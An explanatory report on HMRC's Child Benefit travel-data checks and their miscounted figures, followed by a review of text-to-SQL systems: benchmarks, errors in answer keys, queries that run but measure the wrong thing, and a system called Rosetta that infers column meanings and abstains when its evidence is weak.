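The share of ineligible claimants fell from 54 to 38 percent, for reasons that are not obvious. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision, after the trouble started, to let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in Britain. The auditors agree that this probably made the check easier to pass, so some of the people counted as eligible may not have been.

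The "ineligible" figure is also uncertain, because HMRC ended the claims of people who did not reply. Its monthly figures, which Marks sent to the Treasury Committee, show that the number of ineligible claimants rose from about 1,000 in December 2025 to 9,600 in February 2026, while open enquiries fell from 10,000 to 500. In January, Marks had said that the people with open enquiries had not answered any calls or letters, so HMRC deemed them to have left the country. HMRC therefore seems to have found most of the claimants ineligible because it had no record of a return flight or a reply.

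A claimant's failure to reply was better evidence of ineligibility here than in Australia or Michigan, because the payments had already stopped and a family still living in Britain had a strong reason to get in touch. Pearson ignored HMRC's letter because she thought it was a scam, but she called when the payment didn't arrive. But some people respond late. Between February and July, the number of claimants counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 to 9,300, largely because people asked HMRC to reconsider.

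### Which count is which

The press, ministers and auditors have published many different totals, and most of them are compatible once it is clear what each one counts.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 23,489 (about 23,500) | Late October 2025 | Payments stopped, in an early press report |
| 23,794 | August to October 2025 | All enquiries in the first rollout that began by stopping a payment |
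| 14,994 | 30 November 2025 | Claimants confirmed eligible, later revised |
| 17,048 | End of December 2025 | Claimants confirmed eligible, later revised |
| About 13,700 | March 2026 | Claimants confirmed eligible, after correction |
| 8,829 ("over 8,000") | April 2026 | Claimants confirmed eligible, without those the payroll check cleared |
| 14,156 | April 2026 | The same 8,829 plus the 5,327 the payroll check cleared |
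| About 14,400 | 27 July 2026 | Claimants confirmed eligible, latest figure |

The most misleading figure is "over 8,000", from the National Audit Office's press release. The release describes these people as genuine claimants whose payments stopped without warning, but the same is true of nearly all the 5,327 whom the payroll check later cleared. About 14,000 claimants therefore had their payments wrongly suspended.

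The two revised figures were wrong because HMRC misread its own records, while it was apologising for misreading the Home Office's. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a minister's answer to Parliament, gave the first figure, 14,994, and Marks gave the second, 17,048, to the Treasury Committee a month later. The corrected numbers for the same dates are 10,800 and 12,800. A summary of the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that HMRC had included cases it had assessed for risk but never opened.

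### Why the pilot missed Northern Ireland

The same error affected the count for Northern Ireland. Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, reported 346 enquiries there, but the correct number is 826. HMRC confirmed that 744 of those claimants, or 90 percent, were eligible, compared with about 61 percent across the United Kingdom.

MPs asked why the pilot had not revealed this. Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, replied that it had found about 5,000 suspicious cases, of which "probably only 140" were in Northern Ireland, and that this may have been too few for the problem to become apparent. (The 140 may be an estimate, since it is what Northern Ireland's share of the British population would give.)

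The small number of Northern Irish matches probably explains why the pilot's overall result looked normal. If 90 percent of 140 Northern Irish matches were false, that would be 126 people, compared with about 64 at the pilot's average rate of 46 percent. The extra 62 or so would have raised the pilot's overall false-match rate by only about one and a half percentage points, too little to notice.

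It is a weaker explanation of why HMRC did not find the problem. In a group of 140, chance would almost never turn a rate of 46 percent into one of 90. A table of results by nation would probably have shown the fault if the pilot's Northern Irish results, which HMRC has not published, resembled the rollout's. HMRC judged the pilot by its overall success rate and the money it saved, and neither measure depends much on 3 percent of the cases.

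The problem was predictable without a pilot. The auditors describe the gaps in data on travel between Britain and Ireland as documented, and anyone who lives in Belfast knows that people fly from Dublin. Dáire Hughes, a Northern Irish MP who was representing 14 of the families, told The Detail, "A basic understanding of the north would give them pause."

### HMRC's case for the programme

Despite its faults, the first rollout of the travel data checks identified more than 9,000 people who should not have been receiving Child Benefit, and HMRC puts the gross savings at about £60 million. HMRC's older methods relied mostly on people having told another part of HMRC that they had moved. The alternative would be to ask all 6.9 million families to confirm regularly that they still live in Britain, whereas the travel data led HMRC to contact fewer than 2 percent of claimants. The National Audit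 Office concluded that HMRC should keep trying methods like this one, with better control of the risks.

The £60 million is an estimate, not money recovered. It comes to roughly £6,300 for each ineligible claimant, or about four and a half years of benefit for one child, so it presumably includes future payments HMRC will no longer have to make. It is less than half the £128 million HMRC had expected for the first year, mainly because HMRC completed fewer enquiries than planned.

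HMRC has also pointed out that complaints were few and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. This is weak evidence that the harm was small, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout. HMRC cannot say how long families waited on average for their money.

### The second rollout

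HMRC resumed the checks in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week. It now writes to claimants before stopping payments and gives them a month to reply. If they don't reply, it suspends the payments and gives them another month before deciding. It again checks payroll records at the start of the process. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel passengers to the data, and HMRC drops cases in which the child was born after the supposed departure. The first form has at most 18 questions.

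HMRC also excludes people from Northern Ireland whose recorded journey was to the Republic. That would cover someone from Belfast who flies from London to Dublin and takes the bus home, but not the mother who flew from Belfast to Italy. HMRC at first excluded travellers like her too, but brought them back in April after finding that their rate of ineligible claims was similar to that elsewhere in the country.

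By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. Marks compares this with 39 percent in the first rollout and concludes that the data remain useful. But the 39 percent figure includes everyone whom the payroll check later cleared. Without them, the first rollout's rate was also about half, so there is no sign yet that the other changes have made the selection more accurate. The new rate could still rise, because ineligible cases took longer to close in the first rollout and most of the new cases are still open. Eligible families are better off in any case, because they keep their payments if they answer in time.

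HMRC has since made the revised process permanent. It expects to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, it is considering returning to a longer search period, which it previously used unintentionally, and would add a check that the absence did not come before the claim.

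## Text-to-SQL: queries that run and answer the wrong question

Robodebt and MiDAS each applied a few faulty rules to many people, and neither used a language model. A text-to-SQL system writes a new query for every question. A mistake may affect only one answer, but the next query can contain a different one, and the person who asked often doesn't know enough SQL to check the query.

### From a question to a query

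Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, give a simple example. A table called Orders has columns for each order's number, customer, date, year and amount, and a user wants to know how many orders customers placed in 2023. The system has to match "how many" to SQL's counting function and "in 2023" to a filter on the `year` column:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
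```

The model usually receives the question and a written description of the database, not the table itself. *Database Context Compression for Text-to-SQL on Real-World Large Databases* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) divides this description into three parts: the schema, notes on the columns (such as descriptions and sample values), and outside documents such as data dictionaries. For the largest databases in one benchmark, the description runs to 2.6 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so it has to be shortened. This is risky because many column names are codes or abbreviations that only the description explains, and a careless cut can remove the one sentence the model needed.

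Chen, Bundele and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics*, describe a system that LinkedIn built for its own employees, whose data is spread over millions of tables. It works in four steps:

1. A search program picks 20 tables that may be relevant, based on what the person's team usually queries and on how closely the table descriptions resemble the question. It also fetches example queries and explanations of company jargon.
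2. A language model scores each table from 1 to 10 and keeps the best seven. It then chooses the columns that seem relevant.
3. A model writes the query, along with an explanation and a list of its assumptions.
4. A program checks the query, and a model repairs any errors the check finds. This happens at most twice.

Schema linking means matching the words in a question to tables and columns. It can go wrong even when every column has a sensible name. In a film database, "name" could mean the actor's name or the director's. At LinkedIn, "click-through rate" means different things to people working on notifications and people working on search. The system also has to match words to stored values, for example by turning "last year" into a range of dates or "John" into the exact text in the database.

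### What repair can catch

LinkedIn's check uses a database command to find syntax errors and references to tables or columns that do not exist in a query. The error message goes back to a model, which can search for the right table and try again. Chen and colleagues left checking for wrong column values to future work.

Suppose a manager at an agency asks how many claims are open. The model first writes `WHERE claim_status = 'open'`, but the table has no column called `claim_status`. The database returns an error, the model changes the name to `status`, and the query runs. If the agency stores open claims as "O", the result is zero, which is odd enough that somebody may investigate. If the agency uses "open" only for claims a clerk has started work on and "new" for the rest, the result is a believable number that is too low. The database returns no error in either case. A more careful system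 could list the values in the column and find "O" or "new", but the list would not show whether this manager counts new claims as open.

Repair therefore works well for queries that break the database's rules, because the database enforces those rules and reports violations. It has no record of what the manager meant. *DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which describes a data agent developed at Google, makes the same point about agents that treat successful execution as proof of correctness. Its agent uses a second language model as a judge to compare the plan, the code and the result with the question. Such a judge can notice a forgotten step, but it is much less likely to notice an undocumented convention, because it works from the same files and descriptions as the model that wrote the code.

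LinkedIn's own experts rated 53 percent of the system's answers on an internal test set as correct or close to correct.

### Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

Researchers mostly measure text-to-SQL systems by execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the system's query returns the same result as a reference query written by a person. Three benchmarks have become standard.

| Benchmark | What it added | Early score | Later score |
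|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (2018) | Unfamiliar databases with several tables | 54% (May 2020) | Over 90% (November 2023) |
| BIRD (2023) | Large databases, untidy values, written hints | 40% (March 2023) | 81.67% (by 2026) |
| Spider 2.0 (2024) | Business tasks on very wide databases | 17% (2024) | 31% (April 2025) |

Spider has 10,181 questions about 200 databases and tests systems on databases that were not in their training examples. BIRD has 12,751 question-query pairs, and its 95 databases keep the untidy formats of the real data they came from. Spider 2.0 has 632 tasks from business work, often on databases with more than a thousand columns, and some of its reference queries are over 100 lines long. When Spider 2.0 came out, systems had reached 91.2 percent on Spider and 73.0 percent on BIRD, but the agent in the original study solved only 17.0 percent of the new tasks. Later systems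 have done considerably better than the 31 percent in the table.

The highest published BIRD score in Dave and colleagues' survey is 81.67 percent, from Agentar-Scale-SQL. The survey covers methods up to March 2026, so newer systems may have scored higher. According to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, Google's Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.04 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 72.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9 percent. Google's score comes from the single-model part of the leaderboard. Google Cloud explains that this part excludes systems that run several models in parallel or use another program to choose among their answers, so the two top scores are not quite comparable. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96 percent on BIRD.

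### Scores with and without hints

Many BIRD questions come with a hint. The project's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, gives the example of a question about loans. Somebody has found the convention that the account type must be the owner and written it next to the question, so a system can work out that it needs the filter `account.type = 'OWNER'`.

A mid-2024 version of the leaderboard shows how much the hints help, because it lists a few systems both with and without them. ChatGPT scored 39.3 percent with hints and 26.8 without. OpenAI's Codex fell from 36.5 to 24.9 percent, and a system from IBM fell from 67.9 to 57.1. All three lost between 10 and 13 points, although the IBM system was far better than the other two. Current models know more and probably need fewer hints about general subjects such as medicine or finance, but general knowledge helps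 much less with a code that one office invented.

A high BIRD score therefore shows that a system can understand a question, navigate an unfamiliar schema and apply a stated convention. Systems could not do this a few years ago. The score doesn't show whether the system would notice that a convention was missing. Researchers have tested that more directly by removing column names.

People who build such systems for companies also complain about this gap. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, interviewed six companies and found four difficulties that existing benchmarks do not cover. One is knowledge that a system cannot infer from the data. For example, an analyst has to calculate a share's volatility from adjusted prices, because a stock split halves the price without changing the value of investors' holdings. The best agent answered 57 percent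 of the questions in the team's own benchmark, but that figure is a poor measure of how well agents handle missing knowledge, because the benchmark also scatters data over several databases and deliberately corrupts identifiers, and the team traced 90 percent of wrong answers to poor plans or faulty code.

Scores also fall when a system has to interact to get information. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, 2026) reports that GPT-5, then a leading model, completed 8.67 percent of tasks in one interactive setting and 17 percent in another.

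### "Active employees" in one company's database

*RAG-Driven Data Quality Governance for Enterprise ERP Systems* (Bin Vedat, Yarkan and colleagues, 2025) describes a personnel database with about 240,000 employee records. It has 47 tables and more than 800 columns, named in a mixture of Turkish and English. Before the team built its text-to-SQL system, personnel staff waited an average of 2.3 days for the IT department to answer a question.

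In this database, a query about "active employees" needs the filter `employee_status = 'true'`, which the schema does not mention. "Current staff" also leaves out contractors unless the person asks for them, so it needs `is_payroll = 'true'` as well. Suppose the table lists 1,000 civil engineers. Of these, 600 are on the payroll and still working, 150 are contractors who are still working, and 250 have left. A manager who wants to know how many civil engineers are on the current staff needs this query (the table name is invented):

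```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM employees
WHERE role_eng = 'Civil Engineer'
  AND employee_status = 'true'
  AND is_payroll = 'true'
```

The full query returns 600. Without the last line it returns 750, and without the last two it returns 1,000. All three queries are valid, and a manager who doesn't already know the answer might believe any of them.

The `employee_status` filter is the easier of the two missing filters to guess. A model that looked at the column's values would find "true" and "false" and could reasonably conclude that "false" marks people who have left. The payroll filter is harder. The model could identify contractors from the column's name and values, but it couldn't learn from any of the tables that people in this company don't mean contractors when they say "staff".

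The team solved the problem by writing more than 400 lines of rules into the instructions that the model receives with every question. (Elsewhere Bin Vedat and colleagues give the length as nearly 400 lines, including schema definitions and column descriptions.) They also gave the system over 500 checked examples of questions and queries. Models handle documented conventions much better than undocumented ones, but people who knew the database had to supply the documentation first. The schema changes every month, so the documentation needs regular updates.

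### A blank that means "every value"

*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 450 data-analysis tasks from Adyen, a payments company. Many tasks require an agent to work out which fees apply to a merchant's card payments. A file contains over 1,000 fee rules, each with conditions such as the merchant's account type and whether the card is a credit card. If a condition is empty, the rule applies to every value.

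The three rules below are invented to show the effect. A retailer takes a €100 credit card payment, and the payments company adds up the fees from every rule that matches.

| Rule | Account type | Card | Fee on €100 | Blank means "every value" | Blank means "no value" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail | Credit | €0.60 | Applies | Applies |
| 2 | (blank) | Credit | €0.30 | Applies | Does not apply |
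| 3 | Restaurant | (blank) | €1.10 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| **Total** | | | | **€0.90** | **€0.60** |

The correct fee is €0.90, but the misreading produces €0.60, which is a third too low. Over 10,000 such payments, the error comes to €3,000. For a restaurant that takes €100 by debit card, only rule 3 matches, so the misreading changes the fee from €1.10 to zero. An accountant would probably question a fee of zero but might easily accept €0.60.

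The simplest code produces the misreading. In SQL, the filter `account_type = 'Retail'` drops rule 2, whose account type is NULL. The correct version has to mention the blank:

```
WHERE (account_type = 'Retail' OR account_type IS NULL)
```

The same thing happens in Python, where a search for "Retail" in an empty list finds nothing.

A thoughtful reader could work out this convention without the manual. Egg and colleagues print a real rule that leaves five of its nine conditions empty. If a blank meant "no value", the rule could never apply to any payment and there would be no reason to keep it. But this reasoning depends on knowing what the table is for, because a blank can mean something else elsewhere, as it did in the column of "Y" entries and blanks described earlier, where it meant "no".

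Egg and colleagues also print the full record of an attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, to list the fees that applied to one shop on one day. Its code handled the blanks correctly, accepting a rule if the account type was either empty or the shop's own. But some rules also depend on a merchant's fraud rate and payment volume for the month, and the agent never calculated these, although it had loaded the manual that explains them. It left those conditions out of its check, as if they were blank in every rule, so its list of 32 fees included some that did not apply. The team observed that agents follow a rule fairly well when the documents state it outright, as with a formula, and are more likely to fail when a rule is only implied or several rules work together.

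### Queries that measured something else

Mahmud and Kandogan (2026), in *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, counted how often a query runs but measures the wrong thing. They call this an operationalization failure, because operationalizing an idea means turning it into something that can be calculated. They used three datasets: financial records from BIRD, traffic collisions in New York City, and anonymised personnel data from a company. They wrote 250 analytical questions, of which 236 were feasible.

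An agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote and ran a query for each question. It had the schema, column descriptions, column statistics and sample values, but no guidance about the subject. The researchers then read each query and its result. They counted a failure when the query was valid and ran successfully but reflected a different interpretation from the one in the question. They found such failures in 153 of the 236 cases, or 65 percent.

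| Kind of failure | Share | Wording of the question | What the query did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 28% | "Severe collisions" | Counted those with 10 or more people injured |
| Process over time | 26% | "Sustained negative balance" | Looked for any balance below zero |
| Outside policy | 19% | "Reportable transactions" | Took amounts over 50,000 |
| Wrong role for a column | 14% | "Most demanding job titles" | Ranked titles by how often they appeared |
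| Faulty quantity | 13% | "Highest fatality rate" | Ranked by total deaths |

Invented numbers can illustrate the last row. If one junction has 1,000 collisions and 5 deaths, and another has 100 collisions and 3 deaths, the second has six times the fatality rate, but the query ranks the first higher. In another case, the agent calculated the total repayment on a loan by adding the amount borrowed to all the monthly payments, so it counted the borrowed money twice.

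Mahmud and Kandogan repeated the exercise on questions that other people had written for BIRD. In a set of financial questions, 19 of 31 queries (61 percent) failed in this way. On 145 questions that BIRD labels "challenging", covering 11 databases, the agent produced a query that ran for 130, and 88 of those (68 percent) failed. These results make it less likely that the first figure came from oddly worded questions.

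The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern, because the researchers judged the failures themselves and many of the questions use words with no single correct meaning. For example, the researchers suggest defining an "unusually large" withdrawal as one more than two standard deviations above the average. That is more defensible than a round number like 10,000, but a bank's fraud team might choose a different definition. GPT-4o is also well behind current models.

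A better model would help with some of these failures more than others. Anyone who knows the terms can see that total deaths are not a rate and that a single negative balance is not "sustained". A better model would help less when the answer depends on outside policy, such as a regulator's or company's decision about which transactions are reportable. If the threshold is not in the database, even a very capable model can only guess it or ask. These failures, about a fifth of the total, are the most similar to the government errors, which came from undocumented conventions. In the vague comparisons, often nobody has settled on a definition.

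### Errors in the answer keys

All the benchmark scores depend on the reference queries being right. Jin and Zhu (2026) checked two sets of them in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. An AI reviewer ran test queries against each database and reported possible faults, and people who knew SQL decided which were real. The review found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8 percent) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of BIRD's development questions. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 for one brand of database, it found errors in 76 of the 121 examples with public answers (62.8 percent). An earlier check of BIRD Mini-Dev had found errors in 32 percent.

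In more than half of the flawed examples in each set, the people who wrote the answers had misunderstood the data or the schema, which is the same kind of mistake the benchmarks are supposed to detect in machines. In BIRD's database of California schools, the column `rtype` separates schools, marked "S", from school districts, but the documentation labels it "unuseful". Several reference queries about schools leave out the filter `rtype = 'S'`, so they can include districts. A system that examined the column and used it correctly could lose marks.

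In BIRD's Formula 1 data, a status such as "+1 Lap" means that a driver finished the race one lap behind the leader. The reference queries for five questions wrongly exclude these drivers from the finishers. One of BIRD's hints also wrongly defines "K-12" as grades 1 through 12, which omits kindergarten. A system that follows this hint matches the reference answer but gives the user the wrong enrolment figure.

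Some reference answers depend on choices that aren't stated in the question. For seven questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, the scoring program marks an answer wrong unless the system deletes the quotation marks from its results. A plausible explanation for such gaps, from Tu, Wang and colleagues' *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), is that people who write a test get used to their own solution and assume its hidden choices are obvious. The paper reports 12 faults in a benchmark of scientific data analysis that had already gone through several rounds of expert review, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the reference solution used a different data file from the one named in the instructions. Undocumented conventions in office databases probably arise in much the same way, since people who know a rule have no reason to write it down for themselves.

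To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that had errors. They then ran 16 publicly available systems on the original and corrected versions. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent accuracy and from seventh place to joint first, while SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56 to 52 percent. Some systems moved as many as nine places in the ranking.

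The benchmark's mistakes explain only some of CHESS's errors. Its results changed from wrong to right on 26 questions. In 12 of these, Jin and Zhu had corrected only the reference query, and CHESS's original query had been right in 11 of the 12. In the other 14, they had also reworded the question or its hint, often to remove an ambiguity, so CHESS was answering a clearer question. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points between two systems could also be chance, so the exact rankings are less reliable than the large change for CHESS.

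Several things could explain how systems score 80 percent on BIRD even if half the answers in a set like this are flawed. The leaderboard uses a separate, hidden set of test questions, which may have a different error rate. A flawed query can also return the correct result by luck. One reference query sorted lap times as text, which would put an 11-minute lap before a 2-minute one, but it returned the correct result until Jin and Zhu added an 11-minute lap to the data. Some systems also make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers. SFT CodeS-15B lost marks on three questions where only the reference query had changed. In two of them, it had counted duplicates because it left out the same keyword as the human annotators, so its errors had counted as correct under the old answer key.

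## What models do when column names explain nothing

Most text-to-SQL benchmarks use column names that are easy to recognise. According to *SQLMorph* (2026), about 80 percent of the names in BIRD's development databases are natural and readable. But *Finding the Right Tables and Columns* (2026) examines another large benchmark, where 71 percent of the columns needed to answer the questions have abbreviated or coded names, such as `mtbfh` and `coordopsref`.

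A single unclear column name can cause a model to write the wrong query. In an example from *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026), a model failed on a question about carcinogenic compounds when the relevant column was called `label` and held values such as "-". It wrote the correct query after the column was renamed `carcinogenic_flag`. *EGREFINE* (2026) cites earlier tests in which leading systems were much less accurate when researchers altered or obscured the names.

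Helwig went further, using a program to replace every table and column name with a meaningless code and to delete the comments and the declared links between tables. The data stayed unchanged. The program kept a list of the old and new names so that Helwig could check each answer against the original database. The main model was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Queries over meaningless names

The Spider test consisted of 396 attempts across 11 databases, with the attempts split equally among three levels of name scrambling. With the original names, the model answered 92 percent of questions correctly. Half-strength scrambling made almost no difference, because it left intact most of the names needed to answer the questions. When every name was meaningless, accuracy fell to 42 percent, and nothing distinguished the wrong answers from the right ones.

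Nearly all of the queries still ran. In a larger version of the test, with 19 databases, almost 100 percent ran at every level of scrambling, but the share of wrong answers rose from 7 to 72 percent.

A model that gets no schema fails much more visibly. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, 500 questions about a database without giving it the column names. It guessed names that did not exist, and 488 of its queries failed with an error. A model given a list of meaningless names knows which names are valid but not which one it needs, so its wrong guesses can run without an error.

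On BIRD, a harder benchmark, accuracy without the provided hints fell from 47 percent with the original names to 7 percent with meaningless ones. With the hints, it fell from 64 percent to 11 percent.

There is independent evidence that coded column names hurt performance because they remove meaning, not because models struggle with the codes themselves. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a list of business terms but hid the actual column names, so it had to guess them. It completed 76.8 percent of tasks when the column names resembled the business terms, and 22.2 percent when they were codes such as `c_06e4c`. Most of its successes with codes came from sample queries in the documentation that revealed the codes. The codes did almost no harm when the model could look up which column held each term. It then completed 88.4 percent of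 tasks with ordinary names and 87.4 percent with codes.

### Reading the label and reading the data

Helwig used BIRD's human-written documentation for 799 columns to test what a model can learn from the values alone. The model saw each column's type, its most frequent values and the columns next to it, and had to recover the column's full name, its description and the meaning of its codes. The score is the share of the documentation's important words that also appear in the model's text.

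| What the model had to recover | Names visible | Names destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Full name of the column | 0.752 | 0.074 |
| Description | 0.597 | 0.149 |
| Meaning of the codes | 0.296 | 0.243 |

Part of the drop in the first row is built into the test, because a model that can see a shortened name can often expand it into the full one. But the score for descriptions also fell by three quarters. The score for the meanings of codes hardly changed, because the evidence for those meanings is in the values. So the model relied mainly on the column name to explain a column and on the data to explain its codes, and it was not very good at explaining codes even when it could see the name.

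The size of the fall is uncertain. In a larger comparison, on 680 columns, the same model scored 0.223 on full names when the names were destroyed, rather than 0.074, and Helwig does not explain the difference. A score of 0.223 would still be a fall of about 70 percent.

Some values are recognisable even when the column name is unhelpful. One BIRD database describes a student club, with columns of first names, cities and T-shirt sizes. The model's descriptions scored 0.592 on that database and no higher than 0.27 on any other. On a simulated hospital database without its code list, the model correctly decoded 95.5 percent of 134 diagnosis codes from ICD-9, an international classification. Removing the "ICD9:" prefix made almost no difference. But ICD-9 is widely published, so the model had probably seen it in training. Helwig points out that this result does not show the model could decode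 an organisation's private codes, which appear nowhere else.

Models sometimes classify a column by its name even when the data contradict it. Helwig made seven columns with uninformative or misleading names. The model found the real card numbers, email addresses and bank account numbers behind names such as `c7`. But it classified a column of ordinary whole numbers as credit card numbers because the column was called `credit_card_number`, and it made the same mistake with one called `ssn`.

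### How Rosetta describes a column

Helwig's system, Rosetta, tries to rebuild a missing data dictionary from the data. Its design has six steps:

1. A program examines up to 5,000 values in a column. It records such things as their length, the characters in them, their range and any possible sentinel values.
2. The program compares the values with about 26 known patterns, such as dates and email addresses. For some identifiers it can also check the arithmetic of their digits.
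3. If no pattern fits, a language model may propose one. The program accepts the proposal only if at least 90 percent of the sampled values fit it.
4. The model writes a description, with this evidence in front of it.
5. Rosetta limits its confidence in each claim according to the strongest evidence for it.
6. Claims with strong enough evidence go into the catalogue, and the others go to a person for review.

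| Strongest evidence for the claim | Highest confidence allowed |
|---|---|
| The model's own reading of the values | 0.50 |
| Values fit a known pattern | 0.60 |
| A document is loosely related | 0.70 |
| Neighbouring columns are consistent with it | 0.75 |
| Check digits are correct | 0.85 |
| A document states the meaning | 0.90 |
| At least three accepted queries used the column | 0.95 |
| A person confirmed it | 1.00 |

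By default, a claim needs evidence from the 0.75 row or below it in the table to enter the catalogue without review.

In the column `c7`, for example, the program finds that every value has 16 digits, which fits the pattern for payment cards. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, chosen to make a particular sum a multiple of 10. To calculate the sum, one starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that programmers use for testing, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes. Changing the last digit to 2 makes the total 31, so the number fails.

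One random number in ten would pass the arithmetic check by luck, but a whole column of random numbers would not. If at least 95 percent of the values in `c7` pass, the program's initial confidence is 0.95 or more. Rosetta caps it at 0.85 and adds the claim to the catalogue. The cap is below 0.90 because the check shows only that these are card numbers, not whether they are customers' current cards or cards reported stolen. A document that stated the column's meaning would settle that.

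Another column may also have 16-digit values, but with incorrect check digits. The model may still label them as card numbers with 0.95 confidence. Because the model's interpretation is the only evidence, Rosetta lowers the confidence to 0.50 and sends the claim to a person.

In a test with six kinds of identifier, all six valid columns reached the 0.85 level and none of the six corrupted ones did. A column kept its level when 5 percent of its values were bad, but not when 6 percent were.

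Such strong evidence turned out to be very rare. Helwig had predicted that a few percent of columns would have check digits, but a search of 39,157 columns in public tables found only three, and BIRD has none. Company databases could contain more, because publishers may remove card and account numbers before they release data.

The software Helwig tested also did not fully follow the design. The part that writes descriptions gave every description the lowest limit, 0.50, and saved it without review, even if the text said the column's purpose was unclear. Whether Rosetta made a claim about a column therefore depended on whether the language model wrote one.

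### Better choices, not better descriptions

Helwig compared Rosetta with the same model working alone and with a pattern-matching program that has no language model. All three described the same 680 BIRD columns with their names destroyed.

| | Patterns only | Model alone | Rosetta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of columns described | 100% | 94% | 42% |
| Score for full names | 0.011 | 0.223 | 0.475 |
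| Score for descriptions | 0.061 | 0.244 | 0.330 |
| Score for codes | 0.030 | 0.205 | 0.292 |

Rosetta seems to be twice as good as the model alone at recovering names. But each score covers only the columns the system described, so skipping hard columns raises the score.

Helwig therefore compared the 283 columns that both Rosetta and the model alone had described. Rosetta scored 0.486 on names against the model's 0.518, 0.335 on descriptions against 0.423, and 0.294 on codes against 0.337. Rosetta was no better on names and measurably worse on descriptions and codes, so its whole advantage came from which columns it described.

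Rosetta chose fairly well which columns to describe. It described 55 percent of the columns for which the program had found a pattern or other structural evidence, and 29 percent of the rest. The model alone adequately described 48 percent of the columns that Rosetta described, but only 11 percent of those that Rosetta declined to describe.

The 0.475 is weaker evidence than it looks. Many BIRD columns have no fuller name to recover, so the figure rests on at most 50 of the columns Rosetta described, and the difference from the model alone just fails the usual test of statistical significance. The count of false statements is more convincing. For every 100 columns examined, Rosetta made about 4.0 statements that contradicted the documentation, compared with 7.5 for the model alone. Rosetta's count was lower because it made fewer claims; the claims themselves were wrong about equally often.

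### Asking a model to abstain, and forcing it to

The standard version of Rosetta instructs the model to say when it can't tell what a column means, and Gemini often did. Helwig then ran the same system with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which guessed much more often.

After seeing this, Helwig added a rule to the code that rejects any description supported only by the model's own reading, regardless of what the model writes. For coded values, the rule permits published classifications such as ICD-9 but not arbitrary registry numbers such as US drug codes. Helwig then tested the rule on both models and on a third, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was new to the study.

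| Model | Columns described, abstention requested | Columns described, abstention enforced | Drug codes attempted out of 44, requested | Drug codes attempted out of 44, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 34% | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 39% | 43 | 0 |

The request still had some effect on Sonnet. Sonnet alone described 98 percent of columns, and Rosetta using Sonnet described 16 percentage points fewer. With Gemini, the difference was 52 points. Rosetta's choices with Sonnet also no longer detectably followed the evidence. Sonnet described a column of players' heights as body weights in kilograms, and a column of superhero numbers as hours of the day.

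Sonnet decoded the diagnosis codes almost as well as Gemini, but it tried nearly all the drug codes and got about nine in ten wrong. For a stomach acid medicine, Sonnet working alone named a blood pressure drug from the same manufacturer. Gemini declined to decode any of the 44 drug codes even without Rosetta, so the refusals came from the model and not from the system around it.

The rule guarantees the zeros in the last column of the table. The experiment measures what is lost by applying it. The rule removed 99 of Gemini's descriptions, 289 of Haiku's and 295 of Sonnet's, including some correct ones. For the two Claude models, the removed descriptions were worse on average than those that remained. Gemini's removed descriptions were about as good as the rest, so for a model that is already cautious, the rule mostly discards useful information. Helwig recommends the rule where people will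 use the catalogue without reviewing it first.

### A simpler way to abstain

Rosetta also decides whether to answer each question about the data, ask for confirmation or refuse. A program, rather than the language model, makes this decision by calculating a score and comparing it with fixed thresholds. The score depends on factors such as whether the query ran, whether the result is plausible and how well Rosetta has interpreted the columns.

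On 1,082 Spider attempts, Rosetta answered 59 percent and got 86 percent of those right. It refused 159, only one of which would have been correct. These figures combine easy and hard conditions, including some with complete documentation. When every name was meaningless and there was no documentation, Rosetta answered 25 percent of questions and got 75 percent of those right. That is about 19 right and 6 wrong per 100 questions, compared with 42 right and 58 wrong for the model alone. Rosetta got fewer right partly because it answered fewer questions, but it also wrote worse queries than the model alone, and would have got only 22 percent right if it had answered everything.

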